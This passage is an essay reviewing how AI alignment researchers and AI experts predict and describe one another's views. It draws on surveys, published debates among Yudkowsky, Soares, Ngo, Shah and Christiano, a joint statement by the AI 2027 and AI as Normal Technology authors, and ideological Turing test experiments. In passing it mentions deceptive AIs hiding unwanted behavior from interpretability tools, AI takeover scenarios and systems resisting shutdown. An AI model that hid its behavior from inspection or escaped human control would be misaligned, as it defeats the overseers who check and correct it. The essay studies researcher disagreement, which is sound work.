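AE Studio also found that respondents were more hopeful than they expected others to be about making significant progress on alignment before AGI arrives. This misprediction is the one most closely related to alignment difficulty, and it suggests that alignment researchers may think their field is gloomier than it is. Respondents generally did not believe that current research was on track to solve alignment, but this is compatible with their hopefulness, since significant progress could still fall short of a solution.

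Respondents were much better at predicting which research their colleagues considered promising. They knew that the community was most enthusiastic about testing models and about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside them, and least enthusiastic about theory. Perhaps this was easier because papers, jobs and grants make research priorities visible. But these signs can also mislead people. In a parallel survey of about 250 members of the effective altruism movement, AE Studio found that respondents overestimated how promising other members considered work on AI risk. Their predictions were closer to how the movement's large funders spent their money than to what members thought.

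Berg and colleagues looked for false consensus, but the result on AGI was closer to the opposite. If people had assumed that others shared their view, most would have predicted that the community did not expect AGI within five years. Some individuals may still have projected their own views, if those who expected AGI soon were especially likely to think that everyone else did too.

The format makes some comparisons hard to interpret. Suppose that 40% of alignment researchers expect AGI within five years, and that everyone knows this. When asked whether the community as a whole expects it, they might all reasonably choose "somewhat disagree". The chart of actual opinions would then show people on both sides, while the chart of predictions would have a single spike, even though nobody had made a mistake. This problem doesn't easily explain why people predicted the wrong majority on AGI, but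 it could account for smaller differences. The NLP survey largely avoided it by asking for a percentage.

The statements about capabilities research were also extreme. One was that nobody should do alignment research that has *some* probability of advancing capabilities. Even a researcher who worries a lot about speeding up AI might reject that, because almost all useful research carries that risk. Berg and colleagues suggest that respondents thought capabilities were already advancing too fast for alignment research to make much difference. That may be right, but respondents could also have been reacting to the wording.

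When AE Studio announced the results on LessWrong, a commenter who had started but not finished the survey suspected that respondents were more junior and less involved in the field than readers would assume. The survey team replied that about 80% had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year, and listed employers that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. This shows that many respondents were alignment researchers, but not that they were typical, since an organization needed only one respondent to be listed.

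An unrepresentative sample is a bigger problem here than in an ordinary opinion poll because it can make accurate predictions look wrong. Respondents may have been predicting the views of the field's best-known researchers, who may have expected AGI within five years but ignored a call for participants on LessWrong.

### Guesses about how worried colleagues are

An earlier, smaller survey dealt more directly with alignment. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 answered. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and second because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%. The second question is close to a question about alignment difficulty,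 though the answer also depends on how much damage misaligned systems would do.

Bensinger had already predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organizations, including MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind, would give more than a 10% chance to a statement much like his first question. In his survey, only 11 of the 19 respondents he could count (58%) did so. Among technical safety researchers, 10 of 15 did. He thought opinion had probably shifted since he formed the prediction in 2017, but that the result also cast some doubt on his original claim. Like the most worried participants in the 2022 tournament, he overestimated other people's concern.

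Other people made the opposite mistake. In *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, Bensinger invited readers to guess the results before he published them. Six guesses at the median answer to the first question were 5%, 6%, 10%, 15%, 15% and 64%, so all but one were below the real figure of 20%. One of these people's own estimate of the risk was 20%, but they assumed that others would put it lower. Six volunteers are too few to prove much about the field, but their guesses show that concerned people do not always overestimate how many others share their concern.

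The correct answer also depended on the survey. Another survey of AI risk researchers, with 75 respondents, asked about existential catastrophe from AI in general, including deliberate misuse. That should have produced higher estimates than Bensinger's question about AI systems that do not do what their deployers intended, but the median was only 10%, far below Bensinger's result. A smaller share of its respondents came from MIRI, and people had to choose from a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

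### Predicting a community and describing a rival

Someone can predict how many people in a field agree with a statement without knowing why they agree. An NLP researcher could have guessed that 36% of colleagues considered a catastrophe plausible without being able to give a single argument for that view. Conversely, Thorstad can explain the argument for instrumental convergence in detail, but that doesn't mean he knows how many AI researchers accept it.

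A researcher guessing her colleagues' opinions belongs to the group she is guessing about, so her own opinion is a small piece of evidence about theirs. Without other information, she can sensibly assume that they roughly agree with her. The same assumption would be a serious mistake if she were describing the views of people who disagree with her.

Wrong beliefs about how many colleagues hold a view can still do harm. Michael and colleagues give the example of a researcher who avoids an important topic because she thinks the community does not value it. Others waste effort defending a view that most readers already hold, or build an argument on a premise that many readers reject. An alignment researcher who wrongly believes that all her colleagues expect AGI within five years might leave her reasons for doubting it out of a paper. Researchers who disagree with her would find it harder to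 learn what people like her believe, so misjudging how many people hold a view could eventually lead researchers to misunderstand the view itself.

### Whether AI experts know the concerned side's concepts

Field asked 111 researchers how well they knew four ideas from the AI safety literature. The survey did not ask anyone to guess other people's answers, but it is useful here because people who have never encountered an argument can't attribute it to those who make it. Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9%, or roughly ten people, worked on AI safety.

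| Concept | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors) | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (the idea that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed) | 8% | 77% |

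Of the respondents, 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and about 16% more knew a little about it. The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which leaves out those who knew a little.

Not knowing about instrumental convergence is a much more important gap than not knowing about coherent extrapolated volition, because MIRI's case depends on instrumental convergence. Someone unfamiliar with the idea could know that MIRI expects extinction but have to guess why. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal about which goals an AI should have, and a person doesn't need to know it to follow MIRI's argument that developers can't reliably give an AI *any* chosen goal.

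Some respondents seem to have done something like this. When Field asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one person named the belief that AGI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in films. The case for instrumental convergence doesn't require consciousness or hostility. Another named the belief that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about large language models. Field published only a selection of these answers, and respondents may have been describing the public's beliefs rather than those of safety researchers.

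Not knowing a term is weak evidence of not knowing the idea behind it, since far more respondents expected drives toward self-preservation than knew instrumental convergence well. Respondents also rated their own familiarity without being tested, so some who claimed to know the concept well might have explained it badly, and some who had never heard its name might have worked out the argument themselves.

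It is also unclear whether unfamiliarity with safety concepts makes people skeptical of AI risk. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest. But that group had only about 23 people, and the gap would have nearly closed if three of them had answered differently. The gap was larger for scalable oversight, where 15% of those who knew the term thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Safety researchers may account for much of this, since they know these terms from their work and were already far more worried than other respondents.

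Field describes two clusters of opinion. In one, people see AI as a controllable tool, think they can always switch it off, and consider catastrophic risks overstated. In the other, they see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect it to develop drives of its own. The clusters are sets of answers that tend to go together, and many people don't fit neatly into either. For example, 43% said that people overstate catastrophic risks and 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both. A concerned researcher who assumed that people who gave the first answer dismissed the whole subject would be wrong about many of them.

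Safety researchers may also be unfamiliar with the skeptics' arguments, but nobody asked those in the sample whether they knew them. The safety researchers were somewhat less familiar than others with technical machine learning concepts such as Markov random fields, a way of representing how variables depend on each other. A skeptic might see this as support for one tournament participant's complaint that worried people know little about machine learning. But a person can understand Narayanan and Kapoor's argument without knowing any of the terms that Field tested, because it relies on how organizations adopt technology.

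### The CaML polls

More recent polls show that people want to know where the field stands. In 2026, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings, put 14 controversial statements to a panel of 14 researchers. It then opened those statements and one more to the public on the Effective Altruism Forum, where they drew 1,444 votes. CaML's *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* says the group's staff had talked to many people who had very different intuitions about where the alignment community stood.

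CaML's polls asked people only for their own opinions, so the results can't show whose intuitions were right. Adding the question "What do you think the average answer will be?" to each poll would have shown how well voters knew the other voters' opinions. Asking voters to guess the panel's opinions would have tested their beliefs about a different group.

Neither the panel nor the forum's voters were a representative sample of alignment researchers. Most of the panel's members focused on s-risks, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. A commenter, Howie Lempel, counted about five of the 14 members who seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, and CaML agreed that it should state the panel's focus more prominently.

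The public voters and the panel also disagreed with each other. About 84% of the public voters agreed that deceptive AIs would be able to hide unwanted behavior from tools that inspect a model's internal workings, while the panel was almost evenly split. This question is close to the center of the dispute over alignment difficulty. Some panelists said the answer would depend on how developers trained the system. Anyone predicting the views of "the alignment community" would have needed to know which group that meant.

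Several participants also found the statements too vague to answer. One said his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions. Another changed a vote substantially after reading a comment explaining the question. People who are unsure what a question means will struggle to predict how others will answer it, and some of their errors will come from the unclear wording rather than from misunderstanding their colleagues' views.

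## Published exchanges in which the people described could answer

When one researcher describes a rival's view in print and the rival replies, the reply sometimes shows which part of the rival's reasoning the researcher missed. A survey can show that a researcher guessed a colleague's opinion wrongly, but not where the misunderstanding lies. In published exchanges since 2021, researchers on both sides have made mistakes. They usually knew roughly what their rivals concluded. More often, they made a rival sound too certain, misjudged the purpose of an argument, or attributed to the rival a consequence they had inferred themselves.

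Most of the people in these exchanges are worried about AI. Richard Ngo, Rohin Shah and Paul Christiano, who all work on AI safety, argue with MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about how hard alignment is and how AI will develop. Their exchanges are therefore more directly relevant to alignment difficulty than forecasts of catastrophe are, but they provide little evidence of how well people worried about AI understand skeptics. The main exception is a joint statement from 2025.

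### Overstated confidence

In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky held the first of several long online discussions, which MIRI later published. Ngo then summarized both positions in a shared document and asked for comments. He wrote that Yudkowsky thought whoever builds AGI first must align it to some extent, avoid making it too powerful for their alignment methods, and use it for a "pivotal act" that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one. According to Ngo's summary, Yudkowsky also thought that alignment techniques "will not be good enough" for this.

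Yudkowsky objected to the word "will". He thought the techniques were on course to fall far short, but that declaring they would fail amounted to lying down and dying. In his next version, Ngo increased the shortfall to "very far from adequate" but kept "will", so Yudkowsky objected again. He was predicting what would happen if people carried on roughly as they were. Ngo asked whether adding "on our current trajectory" would fix it, and Yudkowsky said yes.

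Ngo stated Yudkowsky's conclusion correctly but left out a condition, the same mistake a critic makes by quoting MIRI's 90% without its assumption about government policy. The condition matters to Yudkowsky because he thinks the outcome depends on what people choose to do, and without it he sounds as if he sees no point in trying.

The following year, Soares, a MIRI researcher, made a similar mistake about Ngo. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, he wrote imaginary dialogues with people whose research he thought avoided the central problem. One character was a "fairly straw version" of someone with technical intuitions like Ngo's or Shah's. The character listed reasons why the problem might turn out to be easy and concluded that he didn't see why Soares was worried.

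Ngo and Shah both corrected that line in the comments. Ngo wrote that he could see why Soares was worried, and was worried for the same reasons, but did not see why Soares was so *confident*. He gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%. Shah said he was also worried but didn't understand why Soares thought the failure very likely.

Both writers overstated how far their rivals' views were from their own. Ngo made Yudkowsky sound more hopeless than he was, and Soares made Ngo and Shah sound more relaxed than they were. False polarization would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary shortening. A summary has to leave out qualifications, which tends to make both pessimists and optimists sound more extreme, even if the writer understands them perfectly.

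### Mistaken reasons

Shah wrote the Alignment Newsletter, which summarized research for others in the field. In November 2021 he emailed a draft summary of the debate to Ngo and Yudkowsky and asked them to check that he was not misrepresenting them. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022) includes the emails that followed. Shah was well informed and fairly sympathetic, and said he was in "violent agreement" with Yudkowsky that the reasoning needed for high-impact plans is a major danger, but Ngo and Yudkowsky still found a good deal to correct in his draft.

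Shah had introduced the summary as Yudkowsky's "main argument" for expecting catastrophe. Yudkowsky replied that he had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions and would have emphasized other things if asked different ones. Shah accepted this but asked how the argument fitted into Yudkowsky's thinking. It might be his main argument with unusual emphases, something he rarely thought about that had happened to come up, or one of several independent arguments, in which case refuting it would hardly change his view. The published emails include no answer. In the newsletter, Shah (2022) called it "his argument in this dialogue", which is accurate but doesn't tell readers whether refuting it would change Yudkowsky's mind.

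Shah had also written that catastrophe was likely "unless we find a way to constrain the goals" that an AI's plans aim at. Yudkowsky said that he did not think in those terms and would not rule out other kinds of solution. He proposed saying instead that we should expect a catastrophe "by default". His objection was partly about vocabulary, which Bensinger's version of the ideological Turing test is supposed to ignore. But Shah's wording also implied that only one kind of solution could work, which Yudkowsky had not claimed.

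It is harder to say who was at fault in a third correction. Ngo had suggested that fairly limited AI systems might do alignment research without being dangerous. Shah summarized Yudkowsky's view of this as "plausible, but seems unlikely". Yudkowsky replied that it was "just not plausible", because work powerful enough to save the world is dangerous however the system does it. Shah pointed out that the word came from Yudkowsky, who had called the idea "among the more plausible advance-specified miracles we could get". Shah's summary was wrong because it left out "miracles", but the mistake was easy to make, since the original sentence sounds like praise to someone who doesn't know how unlikely Yudkowsky thinks miracles are.

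Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's objection was that Shah had described Ngo's position badly or that the position itself was implausible. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the position was implausible, and that he would not presume to judge a summary of someone else's view. Anyone who collects complaints of misrepresentation has to make the same distinction, because "that's wrong" can refer to either the description or the view described.

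Ngo also corrected Shah, who had described him as hoping for "narrow" AI. Ngo meant any system without world-destroying intelligence and agency, including some quite general ones. Shah had also made Ngo sound more optimistic than he was by writing that narrow AI could save the world but not destroy it, because people would carry out its plans only in the first case. Ngo did not endorse this, since he thought plenty of people would be willing to use such systems for things that could destroy the world.

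Yudkowsky also misread why Ngo asked him for successful advance predictions from his theory of "consequentialism", roughly the idea that capable minds work by searching for actions that lead to a chosen outcome. He understood the request, but suggested that Ngo made it because he had been raised to expect bold predictions from any powerful theory, as when Newton's theory of gravity led astronomers to Neptune. Ngo answered that this made him sound too deferential to accepted standards, and asked Yudkowsky to assume that he was at least making "a more interesting error than that". He wanted to know whether the concept was clear enough to predict anything at all. Ngo would have preferred a full explanation, but Yudkowsky found that very difficult to give, so Ngo asked for predictions as a fallback.

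In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares wrote that many people think he is pessimistic because he considers alignment extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. He called this "flatly false" and said a big reason for his pessimism was that almost nobody seemed to be working on the challenges he considered central. In his next post he described the problem as "normally hard" and said he expected humanity to die because people had not tackled it. Someone who knew only his forecast could easily misjudge how hard he thinks alignment is.

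His readers' mistake is somewhat understandable, because in the same post Soares estimated that, at the past decade's rate of progress, his preferred research directions would need about a century to produce an understanding of minds good enough to align them. He thought that many more researchers might shorten this, but most people would still call such a problem extraordinarily hard. Soares and his readers may agree about how much work is left but describe its difficulty differently.

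### Replies to Soares's imaginary dialogues

Soares's dialogues with other researchers led to the most corrections of any of these exchanges. He complained that few people were preparing for what he calls the "sharp left turn". He expects an AI's abilities to suddenly start working far outside the situations it was trained in, while its good behavior does not carry over in the same way. He warned readers that he had probably misunderstood some proposals and apologized in advance. The table shows five of his descriptions and the replies.

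| Person or project | Soares's description | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth | Mostly trying to describe human values | This came up once in a conversation with Yudkowsky. He mainly studied how minds represent abstract concepts |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a project to get an AI to report what it knows | Would reveal the moment an AI started to contemplate deception | One of its researchers said that nobody should rely on this, because the AI might not know it was being deceptive |
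| Truthful AI, a paper on training AI to be truthful | A plan for making AGI safe | The main author of its appendix on alignment said that truthfulness alone was not a plan for solving any central alignment problem |
| Stuart Armstrong | Wanted image classifiers to ask for help with ambiguous pictures | This was a minor part of the work, and he had repeatedly tried to play it down |
| Shah | Train the AI, keep inner alignment in mind and hope for the best | Make human oversight as strong as possible, so that it catches problems in the AI's behavior and reasoning |

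Soares's mistake about Wentworth affected his judgment of the whole field. He considered Wentworth's theory of concepts a real attempt at the central problem, but lamented that Wentworth was hardly working on it. Wentworth said he was spending most of his time on something very close to it.

The correction about Truthful AI came from one co-author, but Soares had attributed the plan to a different one, Owen Cotton-Barratt, whom he had argued with in person. Both accounts could be right, since co-authors can have different hopes for a paper.

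Soares could not work out Armstrong's views from his public writing, so before publication he showed the section on Armstrong to him and a colleague, Rebecca Gorman, who asked him to use their own words. Soares quoted them at length and then added a short translation into "Nate-speak". Armstrong objected to the translation but also apologized for having "again failed to communicate" what he was doing. The long quotations and the chance to comment in advance did not prevent the misunderstanding, for which both men took some responsibility.

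Shah accepted some of the descriptions of his views. He called one of the imaginary speeches a good account of why he finds MIRI's comparison with evolution unconvincing. He also agreed that the approaches he had in mind did not address the sharp left turn. Soares presented this as a failing, but Shah thought the sharp left turn unlikely and was deliberately working on the situations he did expect. Both men already knew what they disagreed about, so better mutual understanding would not have settled the disagreement.

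Soares left the dialogues as he had written them and relied on the comments to correct any errors, so someone who reads only the post will still get the wrong idea of what Wentworth does. One commenter said they would have been embarrassed to publish criticism of imaginary paraphrases, and argued that a critic who can't pass an ideological Turing test can at least quote what people have written. Another replied that checking every section with its subject would have been prohibitively slow. They had skimmed the discussion and thought that people were mostly arguing about the substance, not complaining about being misdescribed, so even someone looking for the corrections in the comments could miss them.

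### When each side finds the other vague

Christiano, who founded the group behind ELK (the Alignment Research Center), also replied to Soares. Soares had written that ELK seemed to assume an AI would gain most of its abilities through gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of a network during training. Christiano answered that he often thought about other ways an AI might gain abilities, and that his group regularly checked its proposals against them. He suspected that he understood Soares's and Yudkowsky's position better than almost anyone else outside MIRI, but he still found their argument for a sharp left turn too vague to assess.

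Yudkowsky has made the same complaint about optimists. In his discussion with Shah, he said they describe their plans so abstractly that they can imagine a powerful AI when asked whether it will be useful and a weak one when asked whether it will be safe. He thought MIRI was the only group giving concrete examples.

Other people who tried to describe this disagreement got it slightly wrong. Wentworth gave what he called an uncharitable summary of Christiano's method, that it ignored evidence nobody yet knew how to formalize, and asked whether this was mistaken. Christiano replied that he wanted people to be able to point to particular examples of an approach failing and explain why, and that "concrete" did not mean "formalized". Another commenter suggested that Christiano found MIRI vague about problems, while MIRI found him vague about solutions. Christiano said that he found MIRI vague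 about *everything*, and that MIRI would call him concrete only about the parts that didn't matter. The commenter agreed that they had phrased the suggestion sloppily.

When one of the best-informed outsiders can't tell what an argument claims, the explanation is probably part of the problem. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had tried for years to convey his idea of consequentialism, but that most readers had picked up a general style of reasoning instead. He thought people would need to work through exercises to understand the idea, but he had not figured out which ones. It would be unfair to say that a critic misrepresented an argument its author has not yet managed to state. But a critic who doesn't understand an argument isn't in a position to call it wrong either, and Christiano mostly said only that he was not persuaded.

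### What a view implies and what its holder believes

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about how suddenly AI will transform the world. This is a different question from alignment difficulty, and Christiano said the speed of the change had almost nothing to do with the basic reason he finds alignment frightening. But their discussion illustrates a kind of attribution that is hard to score.

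In the transcript by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said that he expected AI to develop like computers, airplanes and most other technologies, and that Yudkowsky expected it to develop like nuclear weapons. He then tried to describe the dispute as Yudkowsky would see it, with the history of technology in general pointing to a sudden change and Christiano choosing odd examples. Neither description was right, as Yudkowsky explained. He expected AGI to be *different* from earlier technologies, and said that if it were just like coal or nuclear weapons, he would not be much more worried about it than about them. Christiano replied that this "definitely sounds right", but complained that Yudkowsky had made no short-term predictions that would show the difference.

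According to a reader who followed their argument, Yudkowsky kept saying that AlphaGo should have surprised anyone with Christiano's view, and Christiano said it hadn't particularly surprised him. AlphaGo was the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Christiano tried to work out how far ahead of the previous trend DeepMind's later Go program had been. He first estimated five or six years, but after converting the program's rating more carefully, he settled on about ten and agreed that this was "just a lot bigger than 5".

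Christiano can simply deny that AlphaGo surprised him, but he might be wrong about whether his theory implies that it should have been surprising. His revised estimate suggests that Yudkowsky had a point about the size of the jump, even if Yudkowsky was wrong about what Christiano had thought. Critics often confuse what a person thought with what the person's theory implies, so the person feels misrepresented and the critic feels that the person is dodging the argument. To resolve this, Christiano suggested that Yudkowsky name the next surprise in advance if he thought he knew where the theory would fail.

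Researchers can also dispute whether an opponent is describing his own position fairly. Yudkowsky called one of Christiano's phrasings "disingenuous" in comments he wrote while reading Christiano's essay on the subject, which appear in a transcript the two published. An ideological Turing test can't settle a complaint like this, because it treats the people who hold a view as the authorities on what the view is.

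### Which statement of a view counts

Sometimes the two sides disagree about which text a critic should answer. In early 2023, Yudkowsky said on the *Bankless* podcast that AI was nearly certain to end humanity. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope set out to answer Yudkowsky's specific arguments, because he had seen people complain that optimists never did. Pope cited the economist Robin Hanson's explanation that small groups with counterintuitive beliefs develop their own internal language, which outsiders don't bother to learn, so outsiders' objections are too general to satisfy the insiders.

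Yudkowsky offered to respond to one point if Pope would choose it. Some readers thought this was too little of a response to so much work, while others pointed out that Yudkowsky had debated critics extensively and could not answer everyone. Readers also disagreed about whether it was fair to criticize off-the-cuff remarks made to a lay audience on a podcast. One argued that it was, because Yudkowsky had chosen to make those arguments to that audience, and correcting them would help the same people. This dispute drew attention away from whether Pope had described Yudkowsky's views accurately. Even if Pope had described the podcast perfectly, he might have missed a stronger argument that Yudkowsky had published elsewhere.

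A view can also change, or appear to. In another online discussion, a critic of MIRI explained that they had been criticizing MIRI's older arguments, as they understood them from a 2017 talk by Soares, while the other person had been summarizing MIRI's current ones. They could both have been right if MIRI's position had shifted; otherwise, one of them had misread it. Critics can avoid this confusion by giving the date of the statement they are answering.

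Readers of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, have disagreed about its main claim for a similar reason. The title is unconditional, but Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about AI built with anything like current techniques. One sympathetic reader took "current techniques" to include whatever the leading companies plan to do next, but thought a narrower reading was also reasonable. A critic who describes a safer method and declares the title false has refuted the unconditional claim but not the one about current techniques.

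Barnett and colleagues answered this book because they considered Yudkowsky the AI safety community's central figure. But Shah rejects the comparison with evolution and thinks a sharp left turn is unlikely, Ngo gave Soares's view about a 20% chance, and Christiano found the argument too vague to accept. All three are prominent in that community. Someone who relied on the book to learn what "AI safety researchers" believe would be wrong about each of them. Soares did something similar on a small scale when he combined Ngo and Shah into one imaginary opponent.

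### A joint statement by two opposing groups

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly become far more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* the same month, and readers have treated the two as opposites ever since. In September, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, included a section on how hard it is to understand one worldview when you are committed to another. Two months later, they and the *AI 2027* group signed a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which lists 11 points on which both groups agree.

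The researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft from his conversations with the others, who then rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Everyone described could therefore reject a description before anyone else saw it. The result corrects several things that each side's readers might believe about the other:

- Narayanan and Kapoor do not think that alignment is solved. They agree that AI systems will continue to be misaligned on the current trajectory, often in ways that tests miss, and that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned.
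- They do not think that *any* AI would be a normal technology. If "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do, arrived within a decade, they agree that things would not be normal at all. They would take it as a sign that their view had failed.
- The authors of *AI 2027* considered strong AGI in 2027 plausible, but earlier than their median forecasts. When they published the scenario, the three who signed the statement had median dates for strong AGI of 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November these had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033, so a summary that was accurate in April was already two to four years out.

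Narayanan and Kapoor have already put their names to the claim that alignment is unsolved, so a concerned researcher doesn't need to persuade them of it. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what happens if alignment fails. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other methods of control to limit the damage. The *AI 2027* authors agree about weaker systems but expect those methods to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so they consider solving alignment extremely important for strong AGI.

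The statement grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where Carlini, Kapoor and Larsen joined an attempt to find strongly held disagreements about the next few years. They found none, and the signatories write in Asterisk, which published the statement, that they were "all quite surprised". This is the best evidence in any of these exchanges that opponents had overestimated how far apart they were. But it relies on their recollection, because nobody had written down beforehand what they expected the others to say.

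Some of the agreement also comes from cautious wording. The signatories agree that it is "possible" that AI will outscore human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, and that none of them would be "that surprised" if AI still could not reliably book a flight by the end of 2029. People with quite different expectations could accept both statements. Narayanan and Kapoor add that high test scores reveal little about how easily AI could do the corresponding jobs, and the *AI 2027* team replies that some of the tests are important evidence. The signatories say they still disagree "wildly" about the long-term future.

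### Deliberate attempts to speak for an opponent

A few people have deliberately tried to argue the other side's case. Liron Shapira, who hosts the online show *Doom Debates* and is very worried about AI, rehearsed Robin Hanson's skeptical case before debating him. This is good preparation because debaters find out which parts of the opposing case they can't yet explain. It tests their understanding only if Hanson, or people who agree with him, grade it.

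Bensinger argued against routine steelmanning in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, but he would approve of the exercise if its aim was to match Hanson's real beliefs. One objection to Bensinger's advice is that people rarely state their claims precisely enough for an opponent to take them literally. Sometimes an opponent has to repair a claim to keep the conversation going, and refusing can be obstinate.

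Shah's emails suggest that a writer can repair a claim and still describe it accurately by checking the repair with the person who made the claim. He had to repair what Ngo and Yudkowsky said because a transcript of two people thinking aloud doesn't contain a tidy argument. Some of his repairs were wrong, and he found out because he asked. Soares, whose post Bensinger helped edit, wrote that with more time he would have revised every dialogue until he could pass each person's ideological Turing test. But checking a few of the dialogues had already delayed publication, and he concluded that checking the rest would not be worth the time.

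### Why these cases cannot give an error rate

The number of corrections in these exchanges is not a reliable guide to how often researchers misdescribe each other, because people who find a summary accurate usually have no reason to say so. Shah's praise for one of Soares's passages is on record only because Shah was going through the dialogue almost line by line. Yudkowsky corrected two of the three passages about himself in Ngo's summary and left the third alone, which may mean he thought it was right or merely close enough.

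Private corrections are also usually invisible. The public can see the flaws in Shah's draft only because MIRI published the emails. Newsletter readers saw the revised version and would not have known how many changes it took. Authors who check their summaries carefully before publication may therefore leave less of a public record than those who don't, so published disputes may show worse summaries than are normal in the field.

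The exchanges also repeatedly involve the same few people. Yudkowsky and Soares take part in most of them, and both they and their critics say their views are unusually hard to summarize. Their opponents were mostly colleagues who had followed their work for years and were willing to spend hours reading long transcripts. A skeptic who has read one article about MIRI would probably make larger mistakes than Shah did, but would be much less likely to send Yudkowsky a draft and ask what was wrong with it.

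## Experiments in which people write the other side's arguments

An experiment can show how often researchers misdescribe their rivals' views because judges see every description, whereas in published exchanges people rarely mention the descriptions of their own views that they accept. Psychologists have run such experiments on war, party politics, health care, veganism, Brexit and vaccines. In most of these studies, people imitated their opponents almost as well as the opponents spoke for themselves. But the imitations were short, and nearly everyone had heard the disputes argued many times. No one seems to have run such an experiment on alignment difficulty, where a good imitation would require some technical reasoning.

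### How well judges spot an imitation

During the Vietnam War, Dawes, Singer and Lemons (1972) recruited students who were "hawks" (supporters of the war) or "doves" (opponents). The students wrote statements that they thought a typical hawk on campus would endorse, and others for a typical dove. A second group of hawks then accepted or rejected the hawk statements, and a second group of doves did the same with the dove statements. Bet On It's *A Hawk-Dove Ideological Turing Test* quotes a later account by Clark McCauley, which gives the number of statements that each group rejected as too extreme:

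| Judges | Rejected, written by their own side | Rejected, written by the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Hawks | 11 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Doves | 8 of 40 | 9 of 40 |

Doves somewhat exaggerated the hawks' views, while hawks barely exaggerated the doves'. Even the larger gap is only five statements, and a gap of that size could easily arise by chance if each statement counts once.

Hawks rejected 16 of the statements that doves wrote for them, or 40%, but they also rejected more than a quarter of those written by other hawks. The 40% rate alone therefore doesn't show how often doves misdescribed hawks. The same caution applies to the corrections that Ngo, Shah and Soares received from the people they described, because nobody knows how many corrections a colleague from the same camp would have received.

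In 2019, Mastroianni, Dana and Nichols ran a much larger experiment on imitating Democrats and Republicans, described in Experimental History. They randomly chose which of the 902 writers had to pose as members of the other party. Writers could earn a bonus by convincing most of their readers. Another 746 people each read 16 statements and earned up to $4 for correctly guessing which were real. They were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance, and did no better with statements from their own party than with those from the other. Readers also thought the fake partisans sounded just as partisan as the real ones.

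Part of the reason is that readers were too trusting and called too many statements real. A reader who calls every statement real will be right half the time and will pass every imitator. A statistical model could tell the imitations from genuine statements about 70% of the time, so they did differ in ways that readers missed. But those differences may have been in style rather than understanding. One person who tried the task online recognized a real statement before finishing it because it was long and rambling and included a very specific local anecdote. An imitator could understand Republicans well and still leave out such an anecdote.

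Yeomans (2022), in *The straw man effect*, was more pessimistic, finding that partisans had only a limited ability to simulate the other side. He asked supporters and opponents of ObamaCare, the American health care law, to describe the most common arguments on both sides, and gave them an incentive to imitate their opponents well. He then used language-processing algorithms to compare the imitations with genuine arguments.

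However, people in that study had trouble telling genuine arguments from imitations, just like the readers of the party statements, so the two studies may agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, software found differences that people mostly missed, so whether the imitators "passed" depends on whether a person or a program is judging. People who hold a view are the right judges of whether someone has described it correctly, but only if they read closely enough to notice mistakes.

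The studies also differ on the kind of mistake people make. The hawks and doves mostly rejected statements for being too extreme, but Yeomans found that imitations were generally less extreme than genuine arguments. A concerned researcher writing as a skeptic might therefore make the skeptic sound more worried than real skeptics are, rather than produce a caricature, much as the most worried participants in the 2022 tournament overestimated other people's forecasts.

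### How often imitated reasons pass

The most detailed results come from Brand and colleagues, who studied disputes over veganism, Brexit and Covid-19 vaccines. They had 600 writers, 100 from each side of each dispute. Each writer gave three reasons for their own view and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people each rated 60 of the resulting 3,600 reasons from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), without knowing which side had written them. Each reason received ratings from ten people on each side.

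Before collecting the data, Brand and colleagues chose two ways to pass:

- **Absolute:** someone who holds the view gives the imitated reason a 6 ("agree") or a 7.
- **Relative:** someone who holds the view rates the imitated reason at least as high as the average rating for that side's genuine reasons, rounded to the nearest whole number.

The table shows the results, with ratings from people who really held the view.

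| Writers | Average rating, genuine reasons | Average rating, imitations | Absolute pass rate | Relative pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
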